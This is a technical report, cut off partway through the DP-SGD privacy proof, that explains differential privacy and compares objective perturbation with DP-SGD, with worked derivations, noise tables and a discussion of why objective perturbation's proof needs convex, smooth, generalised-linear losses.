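# DP-SGD and objective perturbation: two ways to train a model with differential privacy

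## What is private training, and where can the noise be added?

Differentially private training fits a machine-learning model so that the finished model reveals little about any single record in its training data. It does this by adding enough random noise to satisfy a mathematical definition called differential privacy. Of the two methods in this report, DP-SGD adds noise at every step of training, while objective perturbation adds it once, to the function that training minimises. DP-SGD works for nearly any model that gradient descent can train. The standard proof for objective perturbation needs a convex loss, roughly one whose graph has a single valley, a condition that logistic regression meets but neural networks generally do not.

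### What a trained model reveals

A model usually fits its training records a little better than other records, and that difference is enough to leak information. In a membership inference attack, someone who holds a particular record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, a correct answer discloses a diagnosis. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest attacks. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, some with the record and some without it, and measures each model's loss on that record. The attacker then checks which group the target model's loss resembles.

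To run this attack at scale, they pre-trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Against models trained for a single pass over a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Repeating data made the leak worse. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. These results are for one attack, and a better one might do more damage. Differential privacy gives a limit that holds for every attack, whatever the attacker knows or can compute.

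### The definition

A mechanism M is a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a trained model. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one of them equals the other plus a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Ordinary deterministic training is not differentially private. An attacker who knew every record but one could train the model with and without a candidate for the missing record and check which result matched the released parameters.

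The meaning of ε depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Some papers let neighbours differ by replacing one record with another, which amounts to a removal and an addition. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) counts this replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as the add-or-remove guarantee at the same ε. The meaning of ε also depends on whether a "record" is one training example or everything one person contributed. In an illustration from the same paper, a guarantee of ε = 2 per example weakens to ε = 40 per person when each person may contribute 20 examples.

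By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds that the record is in the data by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, and *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) uses this bound to cap the attacker's final certainty. For ε = 1 the bound is about 2.7, so an attacker who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%, and one who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7%. For ε = 8 the bound is about 2,981, and the same two attackers could reach 99.97% and 97%.

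On this reading, ε = 8 guarantees very little. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for machine learning. They admit that the second threshold is a widely used convention that nobody had documented. Part of the justification is that e^ε is a worst case, and common mechanisms protect privacy better than their ε suggests.

The term δ allows for rare failures. A mechanism that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, yet in a dataset of n people it would expose δn of them on average. The usual advice is therefore to set δ well below 1/n. DP-SGD and modern forms of objective perturbation both use Gaussian noise, which never reveals a record completely in this way.

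### Sensitivity, Gaussian noise and composition

To release a vector f(D) privately, we need to know how far a single record can move it. This is the sensitivity Δ, the largest Euclidean distance between f(D) and f(D′) over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. If f sums one vector per record, each of length at most L, then Δ = L when neighbours differ by adding or removing a record. With replace-one neighbours, Δ = 2L, because the old and new vectors may point in opposite directions.

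The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The textbook rule sets σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and holds only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that this rule is also wasteful when ε is small. They calibrated the noise directly from the normal distribution function Φ, which removed at least a third of the variance in their experiments. With μ = Δ/σ, the exact condition is

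δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Knowing that the noise is Gaussian changes the limit on an attacker's success. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for an attack's maximum true positive rate, the share of members it correctly identifies, at a given false positive rate. The table applies them to one Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵ and an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members.

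| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise required, σ | 3.73 Δ | 0.60 Δ |
| Most members caught, knowing only ε and δ | 2.7% | 99.97% |
| Most members caught, knowing the noise is Gaussian | 2.0% | 25% |

A single (ε, δ) pair can understate how private a training run is. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) computed that, for one image classifier trained with DP-SGD for 2,000 steps, an attack with 10% false positives could catch at most 61% of members. The run's (ε, δ) pair alone gives a bound of 99.95%. They also found that a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ and with the same kind of neighbours, and even then the comparison can miss a good deal about how private each mechanism is.

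Training touches the data many times, so the losses have to be added up. Basic composition adds the ε's and the δ's of all the releases, and the totals are what the privacy budget must cover. This is safe but pessimistic, since the worst case rarely strikes at every release. The advanced composition theorem, as Das and Mishra (2024), in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning*, state it, gives k releases at ε each a total of

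√(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1),

at the price of an extra δ′. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 cost 10 by simple addition, but about 1.6 by this formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. For Gaussian releases the arithmetic is simpler still, because the values of μ combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle: the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. A hundred equal releases therefore need ten times the noise of one, and not a hundred times. Privacy accountants, the numerical programs that track the loss of DP-SGD, refine this kind of calculation.

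Anything computed from a private output stays private, provided the computation does not use the data again. This property is called post-processing. It holds because any question about the computed result is also a question about the original output, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every such question. Private training relies heavily on this property. If every noisy gradient is private, then so are the parameters computed from those gradients and all predictions made with those parameters.

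### The training problem and its notation

Most supervised training is empirical risk minimisation: choosing the parameters θ that minimise the total loss over the training records. With a quadratic regulariser, which penalises large parameters, the objective is

F(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is its label and ℓ is the loss. Many papers divide the sum by n. Their regularisation constant, often written Λ, then corresponds to λ = nΛ, and forgetting this factor makes noise formulas look wrong by orders of magnitude.

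| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of training records |
| d | number of parameters in θ |
| L | gradient bound: the longest gradient one record's loss can have, over all θ |
| β | smoothness: the greatest curvature of one record's loss |
| λ | strength of the regulariser, and so the least curvature of a convex objective |
| C | clipping norm: the length to which DP-SGD shortens any longer per-record gradient |
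| z | noise multiplier: DP-SGD's noise on the summed gradients, as a standard deviation divided by C |
| q | probability that a given record enters a given batch |
| T | number of training steps |

### Convex, strongly convex and smooth losses

When the loss has a single parameter θ, its graph shows all three properties. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points of the graph never dips below the graph. A bowl is convex, and so is a valley with a flat floor. Strong convexity rules out the flat floor by requiring the graph to curve upward everywhere at least as much as the parabola λθ²/2, which leaves exactly one lowest point. Smoothness puts an upper limit on the curvature by letting the slope change by at most β for each unit of θ, so the graph has no corners. The absolute value |θ| is convex, but it is not smooth because it has a corner at zero, and it is not strongly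 convex because its sides are straight.

Logistic regression, the standard linear method for yes-or-no prediction, has the loss ln(1 + exp(−y·θᵀx)), with y equal to +1 or −1. The loss falls towards zero as the margin y·θᵀx grows. Its slope with respect to the margin always lies between −1 and 0, close to −1 when the prediction is badly wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) shows that the curvature is at most 1/4. If every feature vector has length at most 1, then L = 1 and β = 1/4. The loss is convex but not strongly convex, because both ends of the curve are nearly straight. When a line separates the two classes perfectly, the loss has no minimiser, because scaling up the parameters that define the line always lowers it. Adding the regulariser makes the objective strongly convex and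 ensures that it has a minimiser.

Logistic regression is also a generalised linear model, meaning that its loss depends on θ only through the inner product θᵀx. The gradient of one record's loss is therefore always a multiple of x, and the loss curves only in that direction. The proof for objective perturbation uses this property.

A very small neural network shows what goes wrong without convexity. It predicts a·tanh(wx) from a single number x, where a and w are its parameters. Flipping the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged, so if a = w = 1 fits the data perfectly, a = w = −1 does too. Halfway between them, at a = w = 0, the network predicts zero for everything and the loss is higher, so the loss has two separate minima and is not convex. The gradient with respect to w also grows with a, so no finite L holds for all parameter values.

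### Three places for the noise

*Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) describes how noise can be added to the objective before gradient descent starts, to the gradients at each step, or to the final parameters. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term and a quadratic regulariser to the training objective and releases the minimiser. At every step, DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

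Output perturbation is the simplest of the three. It trains the model in the ordinary way to find the minimiser θ*, then releases θ* plus noise. The sensitivity here is the greatest distance θ* can move when one record is added or removed.

Strong convexity bounds that distance in a few lines. Let θ₁ minimise F, and let θ₂ minimise F plus the loss ℓ of one extra record. At each minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇F(θ₁) = 0 and ∇F(θ₂) = −∇ℓ(θ₂). Strong convexity means that the gradients of F at two points differ by an amount that grows with the distance between them:

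λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² ≤ (∇F(θ₁) − ∇F(θ₂))ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₂) = ∇ℓ(θ₂)ᵀ(θ₁ − θ₂) ≤ L‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

Dividing by λ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ gives ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ ≤ L/λ. The bound is a ratio because one record contributes a gradient of norm at most L, and the objective has curvature at least λ. Chaudhuri and colleagues use averaged losses and replace-one neighbours, and their bound is 2/(nΛ). This is the same result with L = 1, λ = nΛ and a factor of two for replacement.

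With 10,000 records, L = 1 and λ = 100, the minimiser can move by at most 0.01, and for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the Gaussian mechanism adds noise of standard deviation 0.037 to each parameter. The length of the noise vector grows in proportion to √d, from about 0.37 for 100 parameters to 3.7 for 10,000. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a different noise distribution to get δ = 0, and its typical length grows in proportion to d. Raising λ reduces the noise in either case but pulls the parameters towards zero and away from the best fit.

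The argument also works for objectives that are not sums. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Lowy and Razaviyayn, 2021) applies the method to other strongly convex objectives, including ones designed to control the worst loss over the records instead of the total. Without strong convexity, the bound no longer holds, because the objective can be flat around its minimum, and then a very small change to it can move the minimiser from one end of the flat region to the other.

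Convexity alone can be enough if we analyse the optimiser's path instead of the minimum. *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2016) compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on neighbouring datasets, with the records in the same random order. If the loss is convex and β-smooth and the step size η is at most 2/β, a step on a shared record never moves the runs further apart. A step on the replaced record can, but by at most 2Lη each time. After k passes, the final parameters therefore differ by at most 2kLη, and adding noise scaled to that distance makes them private even if the optimiser never reached the minimum.

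Neither argument carries over to a neural network, whose loss can have two minima of almost the same depth. One record can then decide which is lower, so changing it can move the minimiser from one to the other. Two training runs that start close together near the ridge between the minima can also descend on opposite sides, so that even steps on the records they share move them further apart. Jayaraman and Evans accordingly treat the output and objective methods of Chaudhuri and colleagues as inapplicable to deep learning. Adding noise to the gradients avoids this problem because it requires only a bound on what one record contributes to each step, which clipping can impose on any model.

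## How does objective perturbation work, and why does its proof need a convex loss?

Objective perturbation draws all of its noise before training starts. It has three steps:

1. Draw a random vector b from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates.
2. Find the parameters θ̂ that minimise F(θ) + bᵀθ = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + bᵀθ.
3. Release θ̂ and destroy b.

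The last step matters because the gradient of F at θ̂ is −b, so anyone who learned b could work out the exact sum of all the records' gradients at that point.

With a single parameter, adding the linear term bθ tilts the graph of the objective. The minimum moves to where the slope of the original objective is −b, and it moves farther when the objective curves less. With many parameters, the displacement is roughly −H⁻¹b, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction.

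Output perturbation, by contrast, adds the same amount of noise in every direction, even where the data determine the parameters precisely. For example, consider logistic regression on 10,000 records with 100 features, where the feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. With λ = 5, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, output perturbation adds noise of standard deviation 0.75 to every parameter. Objective perturbation needs σ of about 4.1, by a bound derived below. Near θ = 0 the data contribute a curvature of about 25 and the regulariser contributes 5, so the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of about 4.1/30 = 0.14.

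Chaudhuri and colleagues found that objective perturbation was generally more accurate than output perturbation in their experiments. But in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2024) studied problems where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of records, and found settings where output perturbation does better on average.

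### From gamma noise to Gaussian noise

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed the method in 2008 for logistic regression. Their 2011 journal paper with Sarwate extended it to other linear classifiers and corrected an error in the 2008 argument. In this version, the random vector b has density proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), so its direction is uniformly random and its length follows a gamma distribution. The privacy guarantee has δ = 0.

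ε′ is the part of the budget left for the noise. In the notation used here, Chaudhuri and colleagues set ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + β/λ), and the proof below shows where a deduction of this kind comes from. For logistic regression with ε = 1 and λ = 100, the deduction is only 0.005. With the same ε, nothing is left for the noise when λ is below about 0.39, so the algorithm raises λ to 0.88, which splits the budget evenly between the noise and the deduction.

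In 2012, Kifer, Smith and Thakurta replaced the gamma noise with Gaussian noise in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression*, accepting a small δ. The advantage of Gaussian noise grows with the number of parameters d. With L = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise vector in their gamma version has an average length of 2d, which is 200 for 100 parameters and 20,000 for 10,000 parameters. In their Gaussian version, the length is about 10.1·√d, which is about 100 for 100 parameters and 1,000 for 10,000 parameters.

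### The proof, step by step

Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one extra record (x, y). The proof fixes a possible output θ and compares how likely it is under D and under D′. Let g be the gradient of the extra record's loss at θ, and let H and H′ be the Hessians of the regularised objective at θ under D and D′.

The gradient of the perturbed objective is zero at its minimum, so ∇F(θ) + b = 0. Under D, the output θ can therefore arise from only one noise vector, b = −∇F(θ). Under D′, the gradient contains the extra term g, so the noise vector must be b′ = b − g.

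This step already needs convexity. A minimum of any smooth objective has zero gradient, but a point with zero gradient is guaranteed to be a global minimum only if the objective is convex. The regulariser makes the objective strongly convex, which guarantees exactly one minimiser for every b. Noise vectors and outputs therefore correspond one to one under each dataset. Every θ is the output for exactly one b under D and exactly one b′ under D′, so any output possible under one dataset is also possible under the other.

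**A change of variables gives the density of the output.** With a single parameter, H is just the second derivative of the objective. Noise values in an interval of width w produce outputs in an interval of width about w/H, so strong curvature packs the same probability into less space. In d dimensions the determinant of H plays this role, and the density of the output is

p_D(θ) = φ(b) · det H,

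where φ is the normal density of the noise. The logarithm of the ratio between the two datasets, known as the privacy loss, then splits into two parts:

ln [p_D(θ) / p_D′(θ)] = ln [φ(b) / φ(b′)] + ln [det H / det H′].

If the privacy loss stays between −ε and ε except with probability δ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private.

**The gradient bound L controls the noise densities.** Substituting b′ = b − g into the normal density gives

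ln [φ(b) / φ(b′)] = ‖g‖²/(2σ²) − bᵀg/σ².

The first term is at most L²/(2σ²). The second depends on the component of b along g. In a generalised linear model, g is always a multiple of x, so |bᵀg| ≤ L·|bᵀu|, where u is the unit vector along x. Because x doesn't depend on the noise, bᵀu is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many parameters the model has. Its absolute value exceeds σ√(2 ln(2/δ)) with probability at most δ. This step uses the model's linear structure but not convexity.

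**The curvature bounds β and λ control the determinants.** In a generalised linear model the extra record adds curvature only along x, so H′ = H + s·xxᵀ, where s is the second derivative of its loss with respect to the inner product θᵀx. A standard identity for such one-direction updates gives

det H′ = det H · (1 + s·xᵀH⁻¹x).

The losses of the shared records are convex, so they can only add to the curvature λ from the regulariser. Every eigenvalue of H is then at least λ, and xᵀH⁻¹x is at most ‖x‖²/λ. The extra record's loss is convex and smooth, so s‖x‖² lies between 0 and β. The determinants therefore differ by a factor between 1 and 1 + β/λ.

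This bound fails without convexity, because a record with negative curvature can cancel the regulariser's curvature and leave H with an eigenvalue near zero. One more record can then change the determinant by a very large factor. The regulariser therefore serves privacy as well as its usual statistical purpose, since a larger λ reduces the factor by which any single record can change the determinant.

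The same argument covers replace-one neighbours, except that the two gradients can now differ by up to 2L. The determinants still differ by a factor of at most 1 + β/λ.

The proof requires θ̂ to be the exact minimiser, since otherwise b = −∇F(θ̂) does not hold. AMP adds a little extra noise to the output to account for the error of a real optimiser. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (Watkins and Arora, 2026) adapts the change of variables to a finite run of gradient descent.

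### Why the loss must be smooth as well

A corner in the loss breaks the one-to-one pairing in a different way. Suppose D is empty and D′ contains one record, with loss |θ|. Under D′ the objective is |θ| + (λ/2)θ² + bθ, and its minimiser is 0 for every b between −1 and 1, so the output is 0 with positive probability. Under D the minimiser is −b/λ, which equals 0 with probability zero, so anyone who sees an output of exactly 0 knows that the record is present.

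The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) of support vector machines, where z is the margin, has such a corner. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace it with a curve rounded over a width h on either side of the corner, with curvature of at most 3/(4h). A smaller h approximates the hinge loss more closely but makes β larger, which requires a larger λ. More recently, Chen and Chua, in *Exploiting Hidden Symmetry to Improve Objective Perturbation for DP Linear Learners*, smoothed losses of this shape with a convolution before applying the standard method.

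Corners in the regulariser don't cause this problem, because the regulariser is the same for every dataset. To show this, Kifer and colleagues proved that if a sequence of private algorithms converges to another algorithm for every dataset and every value of b, then the limit is private with the same ε and δ. They applied this theorem to a sequence of smooth regularisers that approximate one with corners. They treated hard constraints on θ the same way, as the limit of increasingly steep penalties. Their result covers the lasso, which penalises the sum of the parameters' absolute values.

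### How much noise the proof requires

Kifer and colleagues give half of ε to each part of the privacy loss. For the determinants, ln(1 + β/λ) is at most β/λ, so the condition λ ≥ 2β/ε keeps this part below ε/2. For the noise densities, they insert the limit on |bᵀu| from the proof and solve for σ. The result is

σ ≥ L·√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε.

For logistic regression with L = 1 and β = 1/4, as before, the two conditions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ become λ ≥ 0.5 and σ ≥ 10.1. Neither bound depends on the number of records or parameters. The regularisation is very light, since λ = 0.5 in an objective summed over 10,000 records is equivalent to 0.00005 in an averaged one.

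However, the noise is 2.7 times the 3.73 that the Gaussian mechanism needs for a quantity of sensitivity 1 at the same ε and δ. Part of the excess arises because Kifer's formula always reserves half of ε for the determinants, even when a larger λ makes them almost equal. The rest comes from the cut-off in the noise term, which treats every draw of b inside the limit as if it were the worst one.

In 2023 Redberg, Koskela and Wang, in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, removed both sources of waste by working with the whole distribution of the privacy loss. For generalised linear models with λ > β, they showed that the size of the privacy loss is at most

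|ln(1 − β/λ)| + L²/(2σ²) + |X|,

where X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation L/σ. The privacy loss of the Gaussian mechanism is L²/(2σ²) + X, so only two things differ. The first is the constant that comes from the determinants. The second is the absolute value around X, which is there because the length and sign of g depend on θ̂, and so on b. In the worst case they could combine with b to push the loss upwards on every draw.

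The resulting formula is twice the exact Gaussian condition of Balle and Wang, evaluated at a reduced ε:

δ = 2·[Φ(μ/2 − ε̃/μ) − e^ε̃ · Φ(−μ/2 − ε̃/μ)], with μ = L/σ and ε̃ = ε − |ln(1 − β/λ)|.

It holds when ε̃ is at least L²/(2σ²), and a second formula covers smaller values. Implementers should take ε̃ from the proof in the appendix, because the theorem in the main text of the published paper omits the absolute-value bars around ln(1 − β/λ). This logarithm is negative, so subtracting it without the bars increases ε̃ instead of reducing it, and weaker regularisation would appear to give more privacy.

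The term |ln(1 − β/λ)| is also larger than necessary. It grows without limit as λ falls towards β, whereas the determinant step above gives ln(1 + β/λ), which is finite for every positive λ. Watkins and Arora's bound uses the smaller term, and Dwork and colleagues extended the analysis of Redberg and colleagues to arbitrarily small λ. The table gives the σ each version requires for logistic regression with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

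| λ | Kifer and colleagues | Redberg and colleagues | The same formula with ln(1 + β/λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

At the smallest λ that Kifer's theorem allows, the published 2023 formula requires slightly more noise than the 2012 one. At λ = 5 it requires only about 40% as much. Choosing λ therefore trades noise against bias, as in output perturbation. Redberg and colleagues suggest taking the smallest λ for which σ stays within a fixed factor of the Gaussian mechanism's noise, and used a factor of 1.3 in their experiments. Here that rule gives λ of about 1.3 under their formula. The rule uses only L, β, ε and δ, so applying it causes no privacy loss.

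The formula can be improved only a little further. Redberg and colleagues consider a record with the linear loss xᵀθ and compare a dataset that holds only this record with an empty one. The minimisers are −(x + b)/λ and −b/λ. Multiplying by −λ turns them into x + b and b, which is exactly the Gaussian mechanism applied to a vector of length up to L. So no bound that holds for every loss with gradient bound L can go below 3.73 in this example, and the formula is within 5% of that at λ = 50.

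### A loss with two wells

Suppose that θ is a single number and that each of n records contributes the loss (θ² − 1)²/4. The total loss, n(θ² − 1)²/4, has two minima, at −1 and +1, and a local maximum of height n/4 between them. We then add the linear term bθ but no regulariser.

No value of b makes a point between −1 and 1 the global minimiser. At one of the two wells, the loss is zero and the tilt contributes −|b|, while at any point between them the loss is positive and the tilt contributes at least −|b|, so the total is higher. The first step of the proof therefore fails at θ = 0.8, for example. When b = 0.288n, the gradient there is zero and the point is a local minimum, but the well on the left is deeper. The equation b = −∇F(θ) still gives a noise vector for this θ, but that vector produces a different output.

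A gap in the possible outputs harms privacy only because its edges depend on the records. Let D hold 100 of these records, and let D′ contain one more, whose loss (θ² − 4)²/4 has its wells at −2 and +2. The gap runs from −1 to 1 under D. Adding the extra record moves the wells of the total loss to ±√(104/101), or about ±1.015, so the gap under D′ runs between those values. Outputs with absolute value between 1 and 1.015 are possible under D but impossible under D′.

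Under D, these outputs occur whenever b lies between about −3 and 3, which happens 23% of the time when σ = 10.1. Each time, an observer learns with certainty that the extra record is absent, so differential privacy fails for every ε unless δ is at least 0.23. Increasing σ lowers this probability only slowly. To bring it down to 10⁻⁵, σ would have to be about 240,000, and noise of that size typically puts the minimiser more than ten times as far from zero as the wells.

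The other remedy is to regularise until the objective is convex. A small λ moves the wells inwards to ±√(1 − λ/n) but leaves a gap between them. The gap closes only at λ = n, where the objective becomes

n(θ² − 1)²/4 + nθ²/2 = n(θ⁴ + 1)/4.

This function is convex, and its only minimum is at 0, the top of the original hump. The regulariser has removed both solutions that training was meant to find. Even this λ is too small for the proof, because the curvature at 0 is zero and the determinant step requires it to be positive. For logistic regression, the required λ is 0.5 for any number of records, but here it grows in proportion to n, so the regulariser always outweighs the data.

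The argument so far assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum. When the objective is strongly convex, a point where the gradient has norm τ is within τ/λ of the minimiser, so the gradient shows how close the optimiser has come. A small gradient gives no such guarantee for a non-convex objective. In the example with 100 records, both wells keep a local minimum as long as |b| is below 38.5, which is true for all but about one draw in 7,000 at σ = 10.1. If b is positive, the global minimum is on the left, but gradient descent that starts near +1 settles in the well on the right. The gradient is zero there too, so checking it would not reveal the error. The released value then follows a different distribution from the one in the proof.

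Checking both wells is easy with one parameter, but for a neural network, a solver usually cannot certify that there is no lower minimum elsewhere. In *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization*, Neel, Roth and colleagues describe earlier analyses as relying crucially on convexity and smoothness, and they change the algorithm to go beyond those analyses.

### Convex losses that are not generalised linear models

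The bounds in the table require more than convexity. In their 2012 proof, Kifer and colleagues state that the difference between the two noise vectors b and b′ is "independent of the noise vector". But that difference is g, the gradient of the extra record's loss at the output, and the output depends on b. Redberg and colleagues pointed out the error in 2023. Agarwal and colleagues, including Thakurta, a co-author of the 2012 paper, found it independently that year in work on online convex optimisation.

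The conclusion still holds for generalised linear models because the noise can affect the length and sign of g but not the line it lies along, and the inequality |bᵀg| ≤ L·|bᵀu| holds whatever the length and sign are. For other convex losses, the direction of g can change with θ̂ and line up with b.

An example is the loss √(1 + ‖θ − x‖²), a smooth version of the distance between θ and x that is useful for estimating the centre of a set of points. It is convex, with L = 1 and β = 1. Let D be empty and let the extra record be x = 0. The output under D is −b/λ. At this output, the gradient g of the extra record's loss points away from 0, in the direction opposite to b. The size of bᵀg is then close to the length of b, which is about σ√d. If g had a fixed direction instead, bᵀg would be a single normal variable of typical size σ.

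For such losses, Redberg and colleagues replace |bᵀu| with the length of b, so the noise part of the privacy loss becomes about L√d/σ. With L = 1 and Kifer's σ of 10.1, this is about 1 for d = 100 parameters and about 10 for d = 10,000. The 2012 calculation allowed only 0.5 for the noise part.

The determinants also get worse, because the extra record may now add curvature in all d directions, so the factor 1 + β/λ can occur d times. Keeping this part of the privacy loss below ε/2 requires λ ≥ 2dβ/ε in general. With β = 1/4 and ε = 1, λ must be at least 50 for a model with 100 parameters and 5,000 for one with 10,000, compared with 0.5 for a generalised linear model.

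These figures are upper limits, and a particular loss may do better. In the distance example, the determinants cancel nearly all of the growth in the noise term, but a bound that takes the worst case of each part separately does not account for this cancellation. Using less noise for such a loss would require a new proof for that loss.

The error went unnoticed partly because the standard applications were generalised linear models. The determinant step in both early proofs already depended on this structure. Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote their losses as functions of a single inner product, and Kifer and colleagues assumed that each record's loss curves in at most one direction. Multiclass logistic regression, which uses a separate inner product for each class, is convex but meets neither condition with three or more classes.

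## How does DP-SGD work, and why does its guarantee hold for any differentiable model?

Objective perturbation protects the minimiser of a convex objective. DP-SGD protects the gradients instead, and updates the model with nothing but their noisy sums.

Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds*, credit Williams and McSherry with the first study of gradient descent with noisy updates. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013), in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*, ran a stochastic version on disjoint batches, so each record affected only one step. Bassily and colleagues drew a record independently at random at every step, which let training run much longer with little added privacy loss. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, combined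 clipping with a tighter method of tracking privacy loss to train neural networks. The algorithm below is theirs, apart from one change of scale.

### The algorithm

The trainer fixes the clipping norm C, the noise multiplier z, the sampling probability q, the number of steps T and the step size η in advance. The starting parameters θ₀ must not depend on the private data, so they are usually random numbers or a model trained on public data. Step t then has six parts:

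1. Form a batch by including every record independently with probability q.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient gᵢ of that record's loss at the current parameters θₜ₋₁.
3. Clip each gradient: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, and a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add a random normal vector with standard deviation zC in each coordinate.
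6. Multiply the noisy sum by η and subtract it from θₜ₋₁ to get θₜ.

After T steps the trainer releases θ_T.

Poisson sampling makes the batch size random. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, a batch holds 600 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 24. DP-SGD adds noise even when the batch is empty, because a step without noise would reveal that the batch was empty.

Abadi and colleagues divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size qn. Dividing by a fixed public number only changes the step size. However, *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual proof covers neither qn nor the actual batch size, since one extra record changes them. A regulariser's gradient, λθ, contains no data and needs no protection, so the trainer can add qλθ to the noisy sum without clipping it. The factor q appears because a batch contains, on average,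 a fraction q of the records.

### One step by hand

Suppose a model has two parameters, currently (1, 2), and the batch contains three records. Let C = 1, z = 1 and η = 0.1.

| | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Record 2 | (−0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| Record 3 | (−0.5, 0.3) | 0.58 | (−0.5, 0.3) |
| Sum | (1.9, 4.5) | | (−0.5, 1.3) |

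If the noise comes out as (0.7, −0.4), the noisy sum is (0.2, 0.9) and the new parameters are (0.98, 1.91).

Without record 1, the clipped sum would have been (−1.1, 0.5), so the record changes the sum by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The change would still have length 1 if the record's original gradient had been a thousand times longer. But clipping also changed the first coordinate of the sum from 1.9 to −0.5, which reversed the direction in which the step moves that parameter, an example of clipping bias.

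The noise in this example is about as large as the sum of the clipped gradients because the batch is tiny. If 600 records had clipped gradients of length 1 that pointed in roughly the same direction, their sum would have a length of nearly 600, but the noise in each coordinate would still have a standard deviation of 1.

The choice of C affects accuracy, because a small C distorts the gradients and a large one adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, a number that itself depends on the data. The privacy guarantee depends only on z, q and T, not on C, because the noise grows in proportion to C.

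### The proof

Let D′ be the dataset D plus one extra record, and suppose training on either dataset has reached the same parameters θ. The proof first bounds how much the next noisy sum reveals about which dataset it came from and then adds up the bounds for all T steps.

For a fixed batch of records from D, including the extra record changes the sum of clipped gradients by a single vector of length at most C, so the sum has sensitivity C. Clipping enforces this bound, so we don't have to derive it from the loss. The small network a·tanh(wx) had no finite gradient bound L, but its clipped gradient sum has the same sensitivity as that of logistic regression. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation zC to the sum gives an ordinary Gaussian mechanism with μ = C/(zC) = 1/z.

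**Random sampling makes each step more private.** The extra record enters the batch with probability q. Otherwise the step treats D and D′ identically. The benefit is easiest to see for a mechanism with δ = 0. Let P be the probability of some set of outputs when the extra record is outside the batch, and P′ the probability when it is inside. Privacy of the unsampled step gives P′ ≤ e^ε · P, so the probability under D′ is

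(1 − q)P + qP′ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P.

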